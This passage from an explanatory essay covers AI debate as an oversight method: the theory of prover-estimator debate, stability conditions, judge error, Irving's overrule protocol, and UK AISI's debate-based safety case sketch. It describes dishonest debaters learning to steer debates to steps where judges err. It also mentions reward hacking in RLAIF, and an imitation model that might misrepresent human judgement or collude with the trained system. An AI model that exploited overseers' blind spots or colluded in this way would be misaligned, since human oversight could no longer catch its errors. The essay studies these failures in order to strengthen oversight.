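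If Alice picks the first interval and says that 10% is too high, she will be right nine times out of ten. Suppose the judge then searches the interval. Alice gains 0.1 each time she is right and loses 0.9 when she is wrong, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too low". If Alice had honestly called the number composite, she would have collected the opening reward.

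### What the theorem promises

The theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn a certain amount whatever Bob does, and soundness means that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to less.

Completeness requires Alice to know the right answer to every smaller question in her argument. The argument must also be stable, which means that small changes in Bob's estimates cannot change its conclusion much. The theorem sets r = ε(1 − ρ)/4, where ε and ρ measure stability, and takes ρ = 1/2. It also chooses d so that the opening reward rᵈ⁺¹ equals 1/n, where n is the length of the question. If at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions meet each requirement, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions an honest Alice earns, on average over the random draws,

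at least (1 − ε)/n.

Soundness holds even if Alice's argument is unstable or its smaller questions are impossible to answer. For every strategy she might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward over all questions to

at most (her share of right answers)/n + η.

Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computation. His strategy fits in a circuit of size O(q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η²), where each gate may consult Alice's strategy. His estimates can be wrong as long as Alice cannot tell, on average, how they differ from the truth.

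Together, the two parts describe what happens if Alice commits to the strategy that works best for her when Bob replies as well as he can. (Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium.) If nearly all questions meet the requirements, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 4ε. For ε = 0.1, this guarantees only that the probability is above 60%.

Bob's circuit is small in theory but not in practice. The protocol can tell honest from dishonest play only if η is smaller than 1/n, so the bound grows at least as fast as n³, and the protocol is sure to save work only on arguments longer than that. The factor 2^(2q) is worse, because the theorem uses a q of order c(8/ε)ᶜ for an argument with nᶜ steps. Even with c = 1 and ε = 0.1, q is about 80 if the hidden constant is one, which makes the factor 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. The proof also shows only that Bob's strategy exists. It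 constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates, and each correction uses true answers that nobody can feasibly compute. Training would have to find a good strategy some other way.

### Evidence that does not fail together

An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing each of Bob's probabilities by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, shifts of up to 10 percentage points in the probabilities of the parts must change the probability of the conclusion by less than 5 points. The table starts with an argument whose parts are all true and shows what happens when Bob independently lowers the probability of each part from 100% to 90%.

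| Argument | Probability of the conclusion | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence | 90% | no |
| Three pieces, all needed | 72.9% | no |
| Three pieces, majority decides | 97.2% | yes |
| Ten claims, all needed, each decided by a majority of seven pieces | 97.3% | yes |

Without stability, a dishonest Bob can hide a large error in many small ones. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, he can claim it is only about 50% likely by assigning each step a probability of 99.3%. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she challenges, she can only show that he was off by 0.7 percentage points.

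Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed that a designer can make any argument of this kind stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over enough independent pieces of evidence. The votes have to be repeated at every level, so the amount of evidence needed grows exponentially with the number of levels. With seven pieces per vote and three levels, each original judgement needs 7³ = 343 pieces. A judge who can settle claims one level higher reduces this to 7² = 49.

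Each piece must also be reliable whatever the others show. The theorem requires it to be right with probability at least 1 − ε/4n given the rest, although a constant such as 2/3 would be enough with more evidence. If the seven pieces behind each of the ten claims all came from one possibly flawed dataset, they would all be right or all be wrong. The same 10% doubt would then reduce the probability that the conclusion is right from 97.3% to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Asking the oracle more questions cannot reveal whether evidence is independent. Someone has to understand where the evidence came from, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can do this reliably even for three pieces. For this protocol, that understanding may matter more than skill at checking each piece.

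### What one level is worth

The reward formula puts a value on a judge who can check larger steps. With ρ = 1/2, r equals ε/8. If the judge can answer questions one level higher, Alice splits one time fewer, and the opening reward rises from rᵈ⁺¹ to rᵈ, which is a factor of

1/r = 8/ε.

For ε = 0.1, this factor is 80. For ε = 0.01, which raises the guaranteed accuracy from 60% to 96%, it is 800.

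| Rounds of splitting | Opening reward, ε = 0.1 | Opening reward, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/80 | 1/800 |
| 1 | 1/6,400 | 1/640,000 |
| 2 | 1/512,000 | 1/512,000,000 |
| 3 | 1/40,960,000 | 1/409,600,000,000 |

These amounts matter because the judge's answer in the last round is always worth up to 1. Multiplying every reward by 512,000 would not help, because the fluctuations from the last round would grow by the same factor. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras estimate that the number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal is proportional to n, the inverse of the opening reward. By that estimate, removing a level at ε = 0.1 reduces the number of debates needed by a factor of 80. Removing the level also lets η be 80 times larger, which reduces the bound on Bob's circuit by a factor of at least 6,400.

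To remove a level, however, the judge must settle claims 6,400 times larger if Alice splits each claim into 6,400 parts. In ordinary recursive debate, where Bob can only guess, the same improvement would raise his chance of finding a single flaw by a factor of 6,400. A stronger judge is again less valuable under a better protocol, although a factor of 80 is still large.

### Objections to the stability condition

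In comments on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then honest arguments of the same form lose too. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof whose steps must all be right. She therefore did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

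The RSA example supports her objection. Alice gains nothing by dishonestly calling the number prime. But if she honestly calls it composite and Bob disagrees, she has to defend a proof that depends on every step, and he can express slight doubt about each one. A judge who can run the test removes this difficulty, because the proof no longer has to be part of the debate.

Barnes still saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. She thought it plausible that her recipe does not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics when they could have relied more on independent evidence. Second, a future protocol might distinguish cases where debaters could find a flaw if there were one, as with the proof of the primality test, from cases where they could not.

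Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob does not. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a different or stronger model, she could steer the debate in ways Bob could not counter, and the guarantee would fail.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob picks claims at random, as he did with the 99 papers. Before each pick, he checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it is, she loses immediately.

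To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each claim a weight. If reversing a set of claims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that allows this, and Bob picks each claim with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose Alice says that each of three pieces of evidence supports her, and the majority decides the conclusion. If her conclusion is false, she has lied about at least two pieces, so a weight of 1/2 on each claim is enough. The sensitivity is 1.5, and Bob finds a lie at least two times in three. If all three pieces must support her, each claim needs a weight of 1, and Bob may find a lie only one time in three.

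Alice's ten intervals for RSA-2048 have a sensitivity of 10, because a factor in any of them would refute her. If the limit is 4, she loses without anyone having to look for the factor.

The guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Bob's best strategy is also the same whatever Alice does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. He needs to understand how the parts of her argument fit together, but he doesn't need to know which of them are true.

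An honest argument still loses if it depends on every one of its steps. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might avoid this by exploiting the limits of Alice's computing power, or by not treating human judgement as a black box.

### Early tests

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The debaters were Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and the judges were larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The training did not work. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the larger one.

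Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, and argue that it is not just a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish that, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. The estimator was also trained to match the judge's verdicts instead of playing for the protocol's reward. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and they do not consider their results a refutation of the theory. The results suggest that a debater must be able to break down a claim sensibly before a better judge or reward can help.

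Other tests have had more encouraging results for debate in general. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores for mathematics kept earning higher scores while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer, only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. That fits the idea of a threshold for judges, but it does not show how a judge above the threshold would handle a flaw that neither debater can find.

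Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original one had too little statistical power to detect obfuscation, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of how common it is. Jacob Pfau, another commenter on the 2025 post, proposed using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often stable arguments exist. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

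## What happens when the judge errs on single steps

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. In a debate, Alice might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and Bob's best reply might rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues responded to this worry by inferring that debate has a threshold of judge performance, above which only the debaters' ability matters. The PSPACE theorem does not cover a judge with this bias, because it assumes a judge who never errs. Whether a threshold exists for judges who make mistakes depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

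### Mistakes that a vote removes

Suppose each judge is right about any single step 60% of the time, and judges err independently. If 101 judges vote on the step that ends a debate, the majority is right about 98% of the time. In a halving debate, only that step needs a vote, so random judging error can affect the debate only once, while a debater's mistakes accumulate over the rounds.

The table shows how many independent judgements it takes for the majority to be right about 98% of the time.

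| Each judge is right | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 |
| 70% | 23 |
| 60% | 101 |
| 51% | about 10,500 |
| 50% or less | no number is enough |

For mistakes of this kind, the judge's accuracy on each step has to exceed one half. Above that threshold, repeating the judgment can make the verdict reliable, so a more accurate judge needs fewer repetitions but does not change which questions a debate can settle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a protocol that averages many answers from a stochastic oracle for the same reason.

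A vote also strengthens mistakes that most judges share. If each judge is right about some step only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about it 98% of the time. If judges are right 90% of the time on 95 steps out of 100 and 40% of the time on the other five, their average accuracy is 87.5%. Voting raises that average to about 95% but lowers accuracy on the five difficult steps from 40% to 2%. Voting is therefore an improvement only if debates rarely end at those five steps.

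### One wrong number in 64

A dishonest debater can often choose where a debate ends. In the earlier debate about the primes below 64, suppose the judge tests 63 of the numbers correctly but always mistakes 57 for a prime, an error rate of 1.6%. Alice then wins every time with her count of 19, because she can always put the extra prime in the half that contains 57, which leaves Bob no other error to pursue. If the range ran up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge could be wrong about only one number in 10³⁰, and Alice would still reach it in 100 halvings. A low average error rate on single steps therefore does not limit the debate's error rate.

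An honest Alice does no better before this judge. If she claims 18 primes, Bob can keep choosing the half that contains 57 until she has to defend the true claim that 57 is not prime, and she loses. The only count Alice can successfully defend is 19, which is what the judge would get by testing all 64 numbers alone. The protocol reproduces the result of the judge's full computation, including the mistake, as it does with the raters in doubly-efficient debate.

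The mistake does not let Alice win with any number she likes. If she claims 20 primes, she has to be wrong about at least two numbers, and Bob can lead the debate to one other than 57. The mistake also doesn't matter if the question is whether there are at least 16 primes, because the answer is yes with or without 57.

The threshold claim can still hold when judges make errors, but it depends on their accuracy at the worst step rather than their average accuracy. At every step a debater can reach where an error could lead to the wrong verdict, judges must be right more often than not, and their mistakes must be independent enough for a vote to correct them.

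Alice does not need to understand the judge's psychology to find the bad step. If she sometimes ends up at 57 by chance, she wins there, and training makes her more likely to return. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do research. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

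Training that removes easily caught errors can greatly lower a reviewer's measured skill. Suppose half of a system's errors are arithmetic slips, which reviewers catch 99% of the time, and half are unjustified assumptions, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers then catch about 60% of all errors. If training eliminates the arithmetic slips, reviewers catch only 20% of the remaining errors, even though their ability hasn't changed. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any that people make, so a reviewer's record with human work may be a poor guide to how well they catch AI errors, even before training changes the mix.

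### Debates about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate with an inaccurate judge on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Two AI debaters see an image that is hidden from the judge. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing single pixels from the digit's light strokes until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from the same number of randomly chosen light pixels. It rules for whichever of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

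The debaters in this experiment planned each move without any training, by simulating 10,000 continuations and using the judge to evaluate who would win. For each image, they played one game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar won if any of the nine succeeded. Irving and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

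| How the judge gets its pixels | 4 pixels | 6 pixels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, without debate | 48.2% | 59.4% | 11.2 points |
| Debate, liar names no digit in advance | 59.7% | 74.4% | 14.7 points |
| Debate, liar commits to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% | 3.7 points |

Debate reduced the gap between the judges from 11.2 to 3.7 points under the strict rule, which made the liar commit to a digit, but widened it under the looser rule. Making the liar commit added 25.5 points for the weaker judge and 14.5 for the stronger one, far more than the 3.7 points that then separated them. The honest debater won about three points more often when moving second, so the order of play mattered almost as much as the choice of judge.

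The comparison supports the idea that good rules can make up for much of a judge's inaccuracy if the debaters play well. But it does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the more accurate judge also saw more pixels and judged a longer debate.

The lies that still succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules caused this. Most of the strokes of a 5 also fit an 8, so the judge may not be able to tell them apart from light pixels alone. An honest debater could refute the 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed only light ones. If this explanation is right, a small change in what debaters may show would remove many of the judge's systematic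 errors without changing the judge.

An image task like this can show that a judge who is wrong about half the time can still support a fairly accurate debate, and that a liar who searches for a judge's weak points will find them. It is less informative about persuasion, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and the judge had no arguments to evaluate. Both debaters could also consult the judge thousands of times before each move, whereas debaters facing a person have to predict how that person will judge. We can't infer from the experiment how many weak points people have when they judge a debate about medicine or law.

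### People who look for confirmation

Studies of human judges suggest that some of their errors are systematic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to evaluate GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated which answer was right, saw GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. About half also received a list of points to investigate that the model had written.

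Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model. Research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for those. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. The lists may not have helped much, since on questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

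A judge who always defers to this model has an average accuracy of 75%, but an accuracy of zero on the 12 questions the model gets wrong. Adding more judges who always defer would not change either figure. The participants did not defer completely, but their errors tended toward deference.

The main experiment did not include a debate. In a preliminary experiment with 192 participants and an older model, half read one AI-written argument for each answer in addition to talking to the model. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the model and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns, and they caution that confirmation bias may be weaker under better protocols or with expert judges.

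Other evidence suggests that an opposing debater does help people revise their beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19, a subject many people already had firm opinions about. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they consulted a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time.

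The direction of a bias matters as well as its size. A judge who favours long speeches need not favour liars, since an honest debater can make long speeches too, but a false belief about the subject helps only the debater who agrees with it. Liu and colleagues gave manipulative tactics to one side at a time, so their experiment does not show how far the effects would cancel out if both sides used them. The estimated effects of the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, but none was individually statistically significant, so it is hard to know which weakness a designer should address first.

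### The same debates before different judges

Carro and colleagues kept the protocol fixed and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology, with three short turns each. The table shows how often different judges were right before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
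| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and people were statistically significant. Debate widened the gap between the best and worst AI judges from about 21 points to 48, whereas with the digits it had brought them closer together. Gemma ended up no better than chance. These debaters had not trained for debate, and each had to defend the statement it was given, so they were some way from playing optimally.

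The way a judge uses an argument may explain part of the difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debates about code and logic in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings of models where debate did not help, judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken, a systematic error that testing the judge alone would miss.

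A judge's accuracy can also change while debaters train against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that how quickly a judge deteriorates during training may matter more than its absolute accuracy. The extra turn that helped the weakened judge brought no advantage with the standard judge, which had not deteriorated much.

Irving and colleagues listed several remedies in case people turned out to be below the threshold: taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, training judges or changing their instructions, and identifying the questions that people cannot judge with confidence. Carro and colleagues' data bear on three of these. The accuracy of group votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence. Among individual judgements, accuracy was 61.3% overall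 but 75% for the most confident 28%.

Panels of AI judges gained much less. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a false belief about the topic in advance. When most of a panel of identical models shared the false belief, a majority vote preserved it, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models got slightly worse. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment does not show which kind of diversity helped.

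The judges' confidence is useful here because the debaters were not trying to exploit it. A debater trained against these judges could learn to end debates at steps where people are confident but wrong, and weighting votes by confidence would then produce more errors.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Another possible response to systematic error is to change the rules of the debate. Geoffrey Irving described one such change in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). He assumed that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may pick up to a fraction ε of all questions, and he decides the answer whenever the debate calls for a human answer to one of them.

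Suppose Alice claims that there are at least 16 primes below 64, and Bob may overrule the judge on one number. Alice now states a minimum for each half of the range instead of an exact count. There are 18 primes, so she can lose two and still win. If the judge wrongly rejects 61 and Bob overrules the judge on 59, she still has 16 and wins.

If the judge believes that 57 is prime and Alice claims at least 19 primes, Bob overrules the judge on 57. Alice can then support only 18, so she loses.

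The rule works because Bob could choose to correct all the judge's mistakes. If Alice's statement survives everything Bob could do, it also survives this, so it is true. An honest Alice can be sure of winning if her argument would survive errors on a fraction 2ε of questions, since the judge may be wrong on a fraction ε and Bob may overrule another ε. However, some true statements lose under this rule. Even when the judge makes no mistakes, Alice cannot defend the claim that there are at least 18 primes, because Bob can strike out any one of them. Her defeat therefore does not show that the statement is false. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate excludes fragile arguments in a similar way.

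Bob could not write out his set of questions in full. If questions are 100 bits long, he would have to mark each of about 10³⁰ questions. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. Once the debaters know the statement, the protocol saves a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff, to say whether Bob may overrule the judge on each question that comes up. Cliff restarts from the same saved state each time, so he cannot adapt his answers to the debate. Alice and Bob both continue from that state, which should let Alice predict which human answers she cannot rely on.

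The protocol also tests Cliff on random questions to make sure he does not overrule too often. If he overrules none of 3,000 questions, we can be 95% confident that his overrule rate is below 0.1%. The test takes no human time because nobody has to answer the questions.

However, Cliff may have to work out a lot in advance, because he must be ready for any question before the debate begins. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices during the debate, but did not know how to do it when different lines of argument can lead to the same question. The guarantee also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving was unsure how much of the guarantee would remain without that assumption.

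### A fraction of which questions?

The limit ε is meaningful only if we specify which questions it covers. Irving distinguished between the questions people normally face and the questions trained debaters put to them, which may be very different. Suppose people are wrong about one in 1,000 of the questions they normally face, but debaters have learned to end half of all debates on a question that people get wrong. The judges' error rate is then 0.1% on the questions they normally face and 50% on the questions that end debates.

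If ε is measured over the questions people are normally asked, a limit of 0.1% is enough for Bob to correct every mistake, but it may also let him overrule many correct judgments. For example, if less than 0.1% of those questions are about a certain branch of cryptography, Bob can overrule the judge on every question about that branch, and Alice can never establish anything that depends on it.

If ε is measured over the questions that debates reach, Bob can no longer so easily wipe out a whole subject when the debates are mostly about it. But to correct all the mistakes in the example, he would need a limit of 50%, which would leave Alice very little to build on. A designer could not detect the problem by testing people on normal questions, because they answer those correctly 99.9% of the time. Irving noted that designers can at least observe the questions debates reach by recording what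 the trained debaters ask. But those questions may change again once the debaters adapt to a new limit.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, illustrated the difficulty by replacing the person with an oracle that always knows whether a program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and ε is measured over all possible programs, weighted equally. The oracle answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overrule all of them. The rule therefore makes the oracle useless even though it is never wrong, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without it.

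Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving made two suggestions. For some questions, a larger team of experts with more time could produce better answers to compare with the judges' answers. This requires knowing which questions to sample, and it misses any mistake that the experts share. The second suggestion is to raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this would base ε on what keeps the system competitive, not on what is safe. His reply did not address the example of the halting oracle.

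The objection is strongest for questions that depend on few judgements. The claim about 16 primes depends on 18 separate facts, so Bob cannot remove enough of them with a small allowance. But whether a given program stops or a given contract contains a dangerous clause may depend on only a handful of facts, which a small allowance can easily cover.

### Human input in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In 2025 UK AISI published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, about an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it. One assumption the sketch depends on is good human input, which means that the judges must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they are asked in debates.

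In the sketch, only systematic error has to be limited, because random errors are expected to cancel out over the course of training. Since a model that imitates human judges would replace them in most training debates, this requires both that human judgements stay close enough to the truth and that the model's judgements stay close enough to the human ones.

Developers could test people's judgements in trial debates. In mathematics they could compare the verdicts with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to fields without known answers. In those fields, they could look for familiar biases but would still miss unfamiliar ones. The sketch also leaves open how much systematic error is acceptable. The main worry about the imitation model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Developers might try to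 rule this out by showing that the model is not capable enough to deceive anyone.

UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, so it limits the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where people may be less biased than on questions of value. The sketch also assumes that a few mistakes would do little damage, and it treats each mistake as if a malicious system had chosen it to be as harmful as possible.

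A research paper that the system writes has to pass several debates about whether it is sound before anyone uses it. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, its chance of passing three is one in 1,000. But three debates are no better than one if the paper passes because of a mistake that judges make every time. The sketch addresses this problem by arguing that the system would have to find a falsehood that escapes the judges very reliably, and that it should not be able to do this often enough to cause a disaster.

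### Correct steps and a wrong conclusion

A debate can also go wrong when the judge evaluates every step correctly. The safety case gives the example of a debater shifting the meaning of a term between parts of an argument, as in the iceberg debate. A judge who sees only one part has nothing to object to. Cross-examination can expose the shift, but UK AISI notes that prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, and hopes a later protocol will combine the two.

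Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with evidence. Suppose ten research papers each suggest that an AI system is safe, and each had a 90% chance of doing so if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it is not. If the papers are independent and the odds were even beforehand, the ten results together make the odds 59,049 to 1 that the system is safe.

Suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a paper reaches a favourable result 90% of the time whether or not the system is safe. The odds that the system is safe then fall to about 10 to 1, a 9% chance that it is unsafe. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change this.

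The judge will find that the work in each of these papers was carried out correctly, so Bob has to challenge the way Alice combined them. The judge must then decide how likely the theory is to be wrong and how much depends on it, which may be harder than checking a paper. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another. The dependence may be hard even to detect, because a group of papers can share a weakness that comparing them in pairs does not reveal.

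AI systems are likely to make the problem worse. If copies of one model write all the papers, they may share the same blind spots because they share the same training. They may also write far more papers than any person could compare. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these by how well another AI system could use them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. People would then have fewer pieces of evidence to check and fewer connections between them to understand. But if the original papers all share a false assumption, studies that predict their conclusions perfectly may share it too.
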